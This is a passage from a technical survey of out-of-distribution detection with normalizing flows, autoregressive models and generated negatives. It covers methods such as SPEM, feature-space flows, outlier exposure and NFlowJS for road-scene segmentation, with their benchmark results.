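| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA images to 32 × 32 for these tests because enlarging the smaller images would blur them and make detection trivial. They cite an earlier method whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CelebA was 0.999 with enlarged images and 0.502 with shrunken ones.

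They also tested 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, snow and compression artefacts. SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for raw likelihood. Its weakest results were for contrast changes (0.60) and fog (0.64).

Computing the two statistics takes little time compared with mapping the image to noise, and SITN doesn't need the likelihood. Its main known weakness is with images that have plain backgrounds. The flow leaves large patches of constant colour visible in the latent representation, even for CIFAR-10 images, so the detector treats some inliers as outliers. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes this.

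Kurscheidt and Vergari, in *Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing*, propose a similar test that can also assess how well the flow fits. The p-values of a correct test should be uniformly distributed on held-out inliers, so a departure from uniformity indicates a poor fit. They find recalibrated p-values useful for detecting outliers when the flow fits well enough.

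### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon counter the effect of low entropy on the likelihood of simple outliers by adding noise, which raises the entropy. If P is the inlier distribution, Q the outlier distribution and σ the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to the outliers, the inliers' average advantage in log-likelihood is at least

(D/2) · ln(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL[P ‖ p]

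This lower bound rises with σ. In an experiment with Glow, adding noise only to SVHN images raised AUROC to nearly 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01.

A real detector doesn't know which inputs are outliers. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore adds more noise to inputs that look less like the training data:

1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors in a memory bank.
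2. Compute the new input's feature vector and find its greatest cosine similarity, λ, to any stored vector. Identical directions give a similarity of 1.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ) · α to the input. Kim and Yoon set α to 0.4.
4. Score the noisy input by its log-likelihood under the flow.

An input with λ = 0.95 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with λ = 0.80 receives 0.08. The method needs no further training, but each test requires a pass through ResNet-152, a search of the memory bank, and a density evaluation.

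The table gives AUROC with a residual flow. The older corrections are two typicality tests, the likelihood ratio, the complexity correction, and a mixture model of latent density and file size. "Noise only" is a version of SPEM that gives the flow the noise without the image.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 |
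| Best of five older corrections | 0.934 | 0.702 | 0.972 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 |
| SPEM, noise only | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| Similarity λ alone, no flow | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.945 |

SPEM does much better than raw likelihood, but most of the improvement comes from the pretrained classifier. Using λ directly as the score did at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten dataset pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. In the noise-only version, λ is the only information about the image that reaches the flow, so the flow cannot improve on it. Kim and Yoon see the noise-only result as evidence that entropy affects the likelihood more than image content does, and they do not claim that SPEM beats λ.

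Another experiment tested whether the flow helps when similarity is less reliable. It used artificial values of λ that gave an AUROC of about 0.76 by themselves. With SVHN as the inliers and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, SPEM raised this to 0.82. But raw likelihood reaches 0.997 on this pair by itself, so adding noise based on a poor similarity measure made the flow much less accurate.

SPEM also fails if the feature network does not detect the change. On rotated handwritten digits, SPEM and λ alone each scored only 0.62.

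### Density in feature space

Since pretrained features are so informative, another option is to estimate their density directly. Kirichenko and colleagues had tried this briefly. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, developed it into a detector:

1. Take a trained image classifier and keep its weights fixed.
2. For each training image, record the output of the layer before the final one. This gives a vector of 512 to 2,048 numbers, depending on the classifier.
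3. Scale every vector to length 1.
4. Train a Glow with ten blocks on these vectors for one pass through the data.
5. Flag inputs whose feature vectors have a low density.

The flow itself needs no labels or outliers. If the system already runs the classifier, the only extra computation at test time is a pass through this small flow.

The table gives AUROC for the feature flow and the best of the other methods in each test. The other methods compute a score from the classifier's outputs, and ReAct limits extreme feature values first. Textures contains close-up photographs of surfaces, iNaturalist plants and animals, and SUN and Places scenes.

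| Classifier | Inliers | Outliers | Feature flow | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Textures | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | SUN | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Places | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Swin-T | ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.92 | 0.90 |

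The feature flow works best on outliers that look very different from the training data. With ResNet50, it does much worse than ReAct on the three datasets of ordinary photographs. Swin-T, a transformer classifier, gives better features for iNaturalist, so the result depends on the classifier as well as the flow.

Scaling the vectors matters because their length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence. Without scaling, a very clear picture of a cat could count as an outlier because its feature vector is unusually long. On ResNet50 features, scaling raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.98 for Textures and from 0.50 to 0.82 for iNaturalist.

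The flow's training must also stop early. In one test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, AUROC fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.84 after about 1,000 passes through the data. AUROC peaked well before the loss on held-out inliers began to rise, so ordinary early stopping would miss the best point. The best stopping time also depends on the outliers, which the user doesn't know. Cook and colleagues therefore trained for one pass throughout.

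Detection depended more on the features than on the type of flow. Glow and a residual flow both scored 0.97 on SVHN, and Real NVP scored 0.92. Cook and colleagues repeated the ImageNet and Textures test with 80 pretrained classifiers. Detection was better when images of the same class had similar features (a correlation of 0.72) and worse when the features spread over more of the available space (−0.68). Classifiers with more spread-out features tended to be more accurate, so the most accurate classifier may not provide the best features for detection.

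A more basic objection is that the classifier may map outliers and inliers to the same features. It is trained to separate known classes, so it can discard other differences. If a deer and a car produce the same feature vector, any flow assigns them the same density, and no later step can separate them. A flow on pixels preserves the differences because every layer is invertible.

The weak results with ResNet50 do not prove that such merging took place. ReAct reaches 0.96 on iNaturalist with the same feature vectors, so they still contained much of the difference. The flow may have failed to detect it, or scaling the vectors may have removed it.

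*Deep Hybrid Models for Out of Distribution Detection* (2022) trains the feature network together with a flow and a classifier, and uses the density of the features to approximate that of the input. Joint training shapes the features for both density estimation and classification, but the approximation can only hold if the feature network keeps different inputs apart.

### Corrections for autoregressive models

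The typicality test, the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction need only density evaluations, not generated samples. They therefore suit autoregressive models as well as flows, even though autoregressive models are slow to sample from.

The other corrections transfer less easily:

- SPEM could use any density model, but a PixelCNN would need the noisy pixels rounded to whole numbers. Kim and Yoon tested only flows.
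- LID estimation and SITN need a continuous, invertible map to noise, which PixelCNN lacks. Masked autoregressive flows have one and compute z in a single pass. They can also provide the singular values without slow sampling, because those of the map from z to x are the reciprocals of those of the map from x to z.
- A masked autoregressive flow could replace Glow in feature space, where it would also need only one pass per input.

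Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, designed a test for autoregressive models that resembles SITN's test for correlation. It subtracts the model's prediction from each pixel value and scales the remainder, called the residual. For inliers, the residuals of an accurate model should be uncorrelated. The test computes

Q = D · Σ r_l²

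where r_l is the correlation between residuals that are l positions apart. For images, the sum includes only pairs of pixels in the same column. A large Q marks an outlier. This white-noise test uses only the average of each predicted distribution, so errors in the rest of the distribution matter less.

The table gives AUROC for single images with PixelCNN++. The two-sided test flags likelihoods far from the inliers' median, much like the typicality test.

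| Inliers | Outliers | Raw likelihood | Two-sided test | Complexity correction | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The complexity correction works well on all four pairs. But it scored only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 outliers when used with PixelSNAIL, another autoregressive model, trained on small ImageNet images. The white-noise test scored 0.85 in the same setting.

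Wang and colleagues also applied the white-noise test to a linear model that predicts each pixel as a weighted sum of earlier ones. This model reached an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, higher than PixelCNN++ with any of these scores. A linear model cannot recognize animals or house numbers, so the two datasets must differ in low-level texture. A high AUROC on this pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognizes unfamiliar objects.

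## How generated negatives are used in training

The detectors described so far use a density model to score test inputs. The model can instead generate negatives, training examples that stand in for outliers, which a classifier learns to be uncertain about. At test time, the detector uses only the classifier and flags inputs for which it spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Since the detector doesn't use the density model's likelihoods, it does little harm if the model gives house numbers too high a likelihood. It matters more where the model's samples fall and how long they take to generate.

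### Real negatives and their bias

The simplest source of negatives is another dataset. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier f and fine-tuned it with the loss

−log f_y(x) + λ · H(U, f(x′))

Here x is an inlier with label y, and x′ is a negative. H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U over the classes and the classifier's prediction. It is lowest when the classifier gives all classes the same probability. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. The detector flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

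The negatives for SVHN and the CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. Those for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, came from a much larger version of ImageNet. The test outliers came from other datasets. The table averages results over those datasets and gives FPR95 as a share of the inliers.

| Inliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
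|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |

The variety of the negatives matters more than their number. A random sample of 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full collection. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, negatives from 10 classes of CIFAR-100 gave an average AP of 78.5%, 30 classes gave 85.1%, and further classes added little. Inliers with added noise did not work as negatives because the classifier learned to detect only the noise.

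Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) show in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that negatives from a narrow dataset can fail to help a classifier detect other kinds of outliers. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN images as negatives and set the threshold so that 95% of inliers passed. Training with these negatives raised the share of SVHN images caught from 13.7% to 99.8%, but lowered the share for LSUN, a set of photographed scenes, from 14.0% to 10.5%. The classifier had learned to recognize house numbers, which didn't help it detect scenes. When they trained an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 images as negatives, it caught nearly all outliers of every kind tested.

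A broad set of negatives reduces this bias but makes it harder to notice. Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* that test outliers may overlap with the negatives, and that researchers competing on a benchmark may gradually adapt their negatives to it. If the negatives include many animals and the test consists of animals pasted onto roads, a high score is weak evidence that the detector will notice fallen cargo. Some fields, such as medical imaging, may have no suitable collection of negatives.

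### Negatives from a GAN

Lee and colleagues therefore generated their negatives. They couldn't sample everything outside the training data, so they looked for the examples that would improve the classifier most. In a two-dimensional test, they placed two classes in a square 100 units wide and scattered 100 negatives over the whole square. The classifier remained overconfident around the two classes. When they instead scattered the 100 negatives over a central square 40 units wide, the classifier became confident only on the two classes and uncertain everywhere else, including the outer region without negatives. The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the negatives around the data were about six times as dense.

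To find such points for images, Lee and colleagues trained a GAN and a classifier together. At each step, three networks learn in turn:

1. The discriminator D learns to distinguish real images x from generated ones. It maximizes log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))).
2. The generator G turns noise z into an image. It minimizes log(1 − D(G(z))) + β · KL(U ‖ P(y | G(z))).
3. The classifier P learns the real labels and uncertainty about generated images. It minimizes −log P(y | x) + β · KL(U ‖ P(y | G(z))).

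The first term of the generator's loss favours images that resemble the training data, and the second favours images that the classifier cannot place in any class. The KL term differs from the cross-entropy in outlier exposure only by a constant.

With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, this joint training raised the share of LSUN images detected from 14.0% to 39.1%, without any real negatives. However, Lee and colleagues chose β, the batch size and the learning rate separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 images from it. A user who does not know what outliers to expect could not tune these settings this way.

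The evidence that the generator finds the edge of the data is also weaker than it first appears. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) points out that the classifier in the original two-dimensional demonstration had already been trained on negatives near the data, so the generator only had to find a boundary the classifier had already learned. When the two were trained together, the generated samples came close to the data but missed parts of the boundary, even after much tuning. Negatives near the boundary are also not always the best. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult negatives, detection improved for the hardest outliers but got slightly worse for noise.

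Later methods also use generated negatives, but produce them with different generators. Grcić and colleagues replaced the GAN with Real NVP in 2020. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) uses a large diffusion model.

### The Real NVP method

Grcić and colleagues also adapted joint training to dense prediction, which gives every pixel a label or a score. Their classifier is a segmentation network that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, building and so on. An outlier usually fills only part of such a scene, so the negatives must too. In *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) had first trained a network on whole road scenes and whole ImageNet pictures. It worked well on images that were entirely familiar or entirely foreign, but poorly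 on mixtures. They solved this by shrinking the ImageNet pictures and pasting them into road scenes.

The Real NVP method pastes generated patches instead. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a labelled 512 × 512 crop of a street scene.
2. Choose a patch size, draw Gaussian noise z of that size and invert the flow to get a patch, f⁻¹(z).
3. Paste the patch at a random position. Keep the real piece of image that it covers, x_c, and record which pixels it covers.
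4. Run the segmentation network on the mixed image and compute its loss, L_seg.
5. Update the segmentation network with the gradient of L_seg.
6. Compute the flow's negative log-likelihood on the covered piece, −log p(x_c). Update the flow with the gradient of this loss plus the gradient of L_seg.

The segmentation loss has one part for each kind of pixel:

L_seg = −Σ_outside log P(y_ij | x) + λ · Σ_inside KL(U ‖ P(y_ij | x))

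The network had to predict the correct label y_ij of each pixel outside the patch and give all classes the same probability inside it. Each patch covered about 1.5% to 8% of the crop, and λ was only 0.001, so that the negatives would not harm the segmentation.

In step 6, the gradient of L_seg reaches the flow through the pixels of the patch, since the flow's parameters affect the patch and the patch affects the network's predictions. The program must therefore differentiate through the inverse of the flow as well as run it. The published pseudocode takes this gradient with respect to the classifier's parameters, but this is evidently a misprint, since in the accompanying text the gradient goes to the flow. Storing the intermediate results for a batch of four images took up to 9.6 GB of memory. Recomputing some of them when needed reduced this to 5.6 GB.

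### Why the samples fall near the edge of the data

The flow is trained with two opposing losses. The likelihood loss is lower when the flow assigns higher density to real patches, which keeps its samples close to the data. The classifier's loss is high when the classifier confidently assigns a sample to a known class, which pushes the samples away from the data.

A one-dimensional example shows the compromise. Suppose the inliers follow a standard Gaussian, and the flow can change only the standard deviation σ of its samples. The classifier is confident between −2 and 2 and uncertain elsewhere, and each sample on which it is confident adds 1 to the loss. The flow's average negative log-likelihood on the inliers is ln σ + 1/(2σ²), plus a constant.

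| σ | Increase in likelihood loss | Average classifier loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

The sum is lowest at about σ = 1.25. At that value, the flow covers the data and extends past its edge, with 11% of samples outside the confident region instead of 5%.

Neither loss measures how far a sample lies from the data. The likelihood loss limits how much probability can move away from the data, and the classifier's loss stops moving a sample once the classifier's prediction for it is uniform. A sample can therefore end up just beyond the region where the classifier is confident, or on the border between two known classes, where the classifier is also uncertain. In the example, 89% of the samples still look like inliers, although the classifier is trained to treat them all as negatives.

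### Scoring pixels at test time

A segmentation network is also uncertain along the outlines of familiar objects, which can produce many false alarms. Grcić and colleagues reduced these with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores, or logits, by a constant T before converting them to probabilities.

Suppose there are ten classes. A pixel on the border between a car and the road has two logits of 8 and eight of 0. A pixel on an unknown object has one logit of 5 and nine of 2. With T = 1, the highest class probability is 0.50 for the border and 0.69 for the object, so the border looks more suspicious. With T = 10, the values are 0.18 and 0.13, and the object looks more suspicious. Scaling flattens both predictions, but the border pixel keeps more of its probability on its two leading classes.

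On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of real road scenes with small lost objects, an ordinary network reached an AP of 3.9%. Training with patches of pure noise gave 4.9%, and training with Real NVP patches gave 6.8%. Adding temperature scaling with T = 10 to the network trained with Real NVP patches raised its AP to 16.5%. Grcić and colleagues don't report a result for the ordinary network with temperature scaling on this dataset, so it is unclear how much of the last gain depends on the negatives.

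### NFlowJS and the choice of loss

Generated negatives that look like inliers give the classifier contradictory targets. If the flow generates a convincing piece of road, the classifier is trained to be uncertain about it but confident about real road that looks the same. Grcić and colleagues addressed this in NFlowJS, the 2024 successor to the Real NVP method, by replacing the KL divergence inside the patch with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence.

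With two classes, suppose the classifier gives one of them a probability p. The two losses are

KL(U ‖ P) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

JS(U, P) = ½ KL(U ‖ M) + ½ KL(P ‖ M)

where P is the prediction (p, 1 − p) and M is the average of P and the uniform distribution U. The gradients in the table are the rate at which each loss changes with the difference between the two logits.

| p | KL loss | JS loss | KL gradient | JS gradient |
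|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.017 |
| 0.9999 | 3.91 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |

As p approaches 1, the KL loss grows without limit because it contains the logarithm of the other class's probability, which approaches zero. The JS loss stays bounded because it compares both distributions with their average M, which gives every class at least half of its uniform probability. With two classes, the JS loss never exceeds about 0.216.

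The KL gradient pushes the classifier towards uncertainty with nearly constant force, however confident the classifier is. If a generated patch really looks like road, this also makes the classifier less certain about real road and causes false alarms. The JS gradient is large only when the classifier is already somewhat unsure, and close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain of the patch's class. This limits the harm from patches that look like road, but JS also does little to correct a classifier that is nearly certain about a patch that really is strange.

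NFlowJS also uses the JS divergence as its detection score, with T = 2. A pixel with a small divergence from the uniform distribution counts as an outlier. The generator is a small version of DenseFlow, and patch sides range from 16 to 216 pixels.

### What the loss and pre-training add

Grcić and colleagues compared losses and scores on the validation images of two road benchmarks. AnomalyTrack contains large unusual objects, and ObstacleTrack contains small obstacles on the road. The reverse KL divergence swaps the positions of the uniform distribution and the prediction. The maximum-probability score is the classifier's highest class probability. All values are percentages.

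| Loss in the patch | Score | AnomalyTrack AP | AnomalyTrack FPR95 | ObstacleTrack AP | ObstacleTrack FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | maximum probability | 57.5 | 29.0 | 95.1 | 0.2 |
| KL | KL | 55.7 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 0.1 |
| reverse KL | reverse KL | 57.0 | 28.9 | 94.4 | 0.3 |
| JS | maximum probability | 63.0 | 22.8 | 96.1 | 0.2 |
| JS | JS | 63.3 | 19.8 | 95.8 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the training loss. On AnomalyTrack, switching from KL to JS while keeping the same score added 5.5 points of AP. Also switching the score to JS reduced false alarms but hardly affected AP. The temperature mattered more than the choice of score. With T = 1, the JS score's FPR95 on AnomalyTrack was 40.0%, twice as high as with T = 2.

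The two networks pre-train separately before they train together. The segmentation network trains for 25 epochs on ordinary road scenes, and the flow learns to model 64 × 64 crops of such scenes. Joint training then lasts 15 epochs. Grcić and colleagues introduced the separate first stage to keep the classifier from overfitting to the synthetic negatives. An untrained flow generates patches that look little like real scenes, and work on outlier exposure had already shown that a classifier can learn to detect noise without learning to detect outliers.

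| Pre-trained networks | AnomalyTrack AP | AnomalyTrack FPR95 | ObstacleTrack AP | ObstacleTrack FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.9 | 27.8 | 90.5 | 1.0 |
| classifier | 61.4 | 21.7 | 94.9 | 0.1 |
| classifier and flow | 63.3 | 19.8 | 95.8 | 0.1 |

Pre-training the classifier gave the larger part of the gain, and pre-training the flow added a further 1.9 points of AP on AnomalyTrack.

### Results on road scenes

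AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack belong to SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of real photographs. The table gives test results from the 2024 paper, again in per cent. Image resynthesis generates a new picture of the scene from the predicted labels and flags where it differs from the photograph. The results in the first two columns come from other segmentation networks.

| Test | Maximum probability: AP, FPR95 | Image resynthesis: AP, FPR95 | NFlowJS: AP, FPR95 |
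|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 28.0, 72.1 | 52.3, 25.9 | 56.9, 34.7 |
| ObstacleTrack | 15.7, 16.6 | 37.7, 4.7 | 85.5, 0.4 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 1.8, 44.9 | 5.7, 48.1 | 39.4, 9.0 |

NFlowJS does much better on ObstacleTrack, which tests for small obstacles on the driving surface only, than on AnomalyTrack, which tests for large objects anywhere in the image. When NFlowJS is set to catch 95% of the outlier pixels on AnomalyTrack, it also wrongly flags about a third of the inlier pixels, more than image resynthesis does.

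Distant objects are harder to detect because they cover fewer pixels. On the Lost and Found road scenes, the FPR95 of NFlowJS rose from 0.7% for objects 5 to 10 metres away to 8.8% at 45 to 50 metres. For the maximum-probability score, it rose from 16.6% to 46.3%.

On StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes, AP rose from 12.7% with the Real NVP method to 22.2% with NFlowJS, and FPR95 fell from 25.2% to 16.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss, because the flow and the training schedule also changed. The newer segmentation network was also more accurate. Its mean overlap between predicted and true regions was 65.0%, up from 59.7%. This overlap fell to 44.9% when the evaluation also counted missed outliers and false alarms, so unfamiliar objects still disrupt the segmentation.

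The detector adds little delay because it doesn't run the flow at test time. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the segmentation network took 46.5 milliseconds for a two-megapixel image, and computing the outlier score took another 7.8. SynBoost, a detector that relies on resynthesis, took more than a second.

### Negatives for the density model itself

Negatives can also correct a density model that will score test inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it for two epochs on pairs of images, an inlier x and a web image x′, with the loss

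max{0, n + NLL(x) − NLL(x′)}

where n is the number of pixels, 1,024 for a 32 × 32 image. Suppose the inlier has a negative log-likelihood of 6,200 and the negative has 4,800. The loss is 1,024 + 6,200 − 4,800 = 2,424. It reaches zero once the negative's value exceeds the inlier's by 1,024. Without this margin, the model could keep reducing the loss forever by lowering the density of the negatives towards zero.

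| Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 | 86.1% | 50.3% |
| Average of eight sets | 0.658 | 0.837 | 66.6% | 46.4% |

The model now ranks most house numbers below CIFAR-10 images, but a threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers still flags 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. The method also works for text, where it raised a word-level language model's average AUROC from 0.812 to 0.992. The negatives come from a dataset, so slow sampling is not an obstacle.

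Flows can learn from negatives in the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can separate two datasets when its training explicitly rewards this. In *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022) train a flow on features from another network to raise the likelihood of inliers and lower that of a second, contrastive dataset. They show that the flow learns the positive part of the difference between the two densities, rescaled to integrate to one.

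For example, if three regions of the feature space contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the inliers and 20%, 20% and 60% of the contrastive data, the differences are 40, 10 and −50 percentage points. The negative difference counts as zero and the others are rescaled to sum to 100%, so the flow should assign the regions probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0%. It should therefore assign little density to features that are common in both datasets, however typical they are of the inliers.

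Zhao, Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Improving out-of-distribution detection in normalizing flows with synthetic outliers*, published in the journal *Neurocomputing*, use synthetic outliers to make a flow a better detector. A flow's own unaltered samples would be poor negatives for a loss that simply lowers their average log-likelihood. If the samples stay fixed while the parameters θ change, the average gradient is

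E_p[∇_θ log p(x)] = ∫ ∇_θ p(x) dx = ∇_θ 1 = 0

because the density always integrates to one. The updates cancel out on average, and the density does not improve. Useful negatives for this loss must therefore follow a different distribution from the flow's current one, for instance because another model generated them or because the program altered the samples.

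## Choosing the generator of training negatives

A model that supplies negatives during training must produce new images quickly to avoid delaying the classifier's training, but it doesn't have to rank inputs correctly by likelihood. Grcić and colleagues chose a normalizing flow and ruled out autoregressive models because they sample slowly. Slow sampling is a serious drawback if the generator and the classifier train together, but it matters much less if the negatives can be generated in advance.

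### What joint training requires

Joint training, as in NFlowJS, makes five demands on the generator:

1. It has to supply fresh samples at every step, so the time it takes to sample adds directly to the training time.
2. The classifier's loss has to reach the generator's parameters, so the program needs a gradient through the sampling procedure.
3. The graphics card has to hold both networks and their intermediate results. Grcić and colleagues cut their batch from 16 images to 12 for this stage because memory was limited.
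4. Outliers on a road vary in size, so the generator should produce patches of any size.
5. The samples should cover the whole training distribution, because the classifier learns nothing about the edges of regions that the generator never reaches.

The table rates five kinds of generator on these demands.

| Generator | Sequential steps per patch | Gradient through the sampler | Networks besides the classifier | Any patch size | Coverage |
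|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling flow | one pass | yes | one | yes, if convolutional | rewarded by the loss |
| Autoregressive model | one call per pixel or more | none for discrete pixels, otherwise through every call | one | yes, if convolutional | rewarded by the loss |
| GAN | one pass | yes | two | yes, if convolutional | not guaranteed |
| Energy-based model | many small corrections | through every correction | one or none | yes, if convolutional | rewarded, but only approximately |
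| Diffusion model | usually many denoising steps | through every step | one or more | depends on the design | rewarded through a bound |

Grcić and colleagues reject autoregressive and energy-based models because sampling from them is slow. They reject GANs for their poor coverage of the data distribution, and because training the generator requires a gradient through the whole discriminator, which they estimate roughly doubles memory use. They report no measurements to support this estimate, and a flow also has to run in both directions at each training step, once to generate a patch and once to score a real one. Their comparison does not include diffusion models.

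An energy-based model usually generates an image by starting from noise and repeatedly moving it towards higher density, with some randomness at each step. The classifier can serve as the energy-based model, so no separate network is needed. But Grcić and Šegvić (2023), in *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, consider this sampling procedure hard to combine with large images and a loss on every pixel.

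Backpropagating through samples is a second obstacle for autoregressive models. A small change in PixelCNN's predicted probabilities usually leaves the drawn colour value the same and occasionally makes it jump, so the sample has no useful derivative. A masked autoregressive flow has a smooth sampler, but the gradient has to pass back through thousands of sequential calls.

### The coverage argument

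Grcić and colleagues justify their choice of a flow by comparing two gradients. Let p* be the distribution of the inliers, P the classifier, U the uniform distribution over classes, and F(P, U) the loss that asks for uncertain predictions on generated images. With a GAN, whose generator has distribution p_G and whose discriminator is D, the joint objective is

E_p*[ln D(x)] + E_pG[ln(1 − D(x))] − E_p*[ln P(y | x)] + E_pG[F(P, U)]

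The first and third terms do not depend on the generator's parameters ψ, so the generator's gradient is

∂/∂ψ E_pG[ln(1 − D(x))] + ∂/∂ψ E_pG[F(P, U)]

With a flow of density p_γ, the joint objective is

−E_p*[ln p_γ(x)] − E_p*[ln P(y | x)] + E_pγ[F(P, U)]

Only the classification term is independent of the flow's parameters γ, which leaves

−∂/∂γ E_p*[ln p_γ(x)] + ∂/∂γ E_pγ[F(P, U)]

The last terms match, but the first term averages over the generator's own samples for the GAN and over real data for the flow. If a GAN never generates trees, it can't learn from its own samples that trees are missing. A flow has to assign a density to every real picture of a tree, and its loss rises without limit as that density approaches zero.

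Suppose that 90% of the training patches show road and 10% show trees. If a fraction v of a flow's samples show trees and the flow is otherwise perfect, its loss is −0.9 ln(1 − v) − 0.1 ln v, plus a constant. This is 0.33 for v = 0.1, 0.69 for v = 0.001 and infinite for v = 0. For a GAN, the outcome depends on the discriminator. Even against the best possible discriminator, omitting trees completely raises the adversarial objective only from −1.39 to −1.31. A GAN can therefore cover the data, but its objective penalizes the omission of a small part only slightly.

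Grcić and colleagues conclude that the flow produces samples along the border of the inlier distribution. Their argument is stronger for coverage of the data than for coverage of its border, because the term that pushes samples outwards is an average over samples and can be low even if they all leave the data on the same side.

Grcić and colleagues state that the derivation holds for any generative model that optimizes the density of the training data, not just flows. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN would therefore have the same incentive to cover all the data. Their case against autoregressive models rests only on sampling speed, and they did not test one.

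### What an autoregressive generator would cost

The published settings of NFlowJS allow a rough estimate of the delay. Joint training uses 25,231 images for 15 epochs in batches of 12, or about 31,500 steps. Each side of a patch is between 16 and 216 pixels long, 116 on average. If the two sides vary independently, the average patch has 116 × 116 = 13,456 pixels.

An autoregressive model that makes one call per pixel and generates the 12 patches of a batch in parallel would need about 424 million sequential calls (31,500 × 13,456). If each call took 1 millisecond, sampling would take 4.9 days, about three times the roughly 38 hours that Grcić and colleagues report for a whole experiment on one graphics card.

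The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Assumption | Sampling time |
|---|---|
| One call per pixel, 1 ms each | 4.9 days |
| One call per colour value, 1 ms each | 14.7 days |
| One call per pixel, 17.3 ms each | 85 days |
| One call per pixel, 1 ms each, then 1.2 times faster | 4.1 days |
| One call per pixel, 1 ms each, then 5 times faster | 1 day |

The 17.3 milliseconds comes from Song and colleagues' timing of cached PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, so 1 millisecond is optimistic for that model. The assumed time per call already includes caching. The factor of 1.2 is the best Jacobi hybrid's speedup over cached PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, and 5 is about the largest speedup that Jacobi methods have achieved with TarFlow. The first row also assumes that all patches in a batch are the same size. If their sizes differ, the batch needs as many calls as its largest patch, which more than doubles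 the number of calls.

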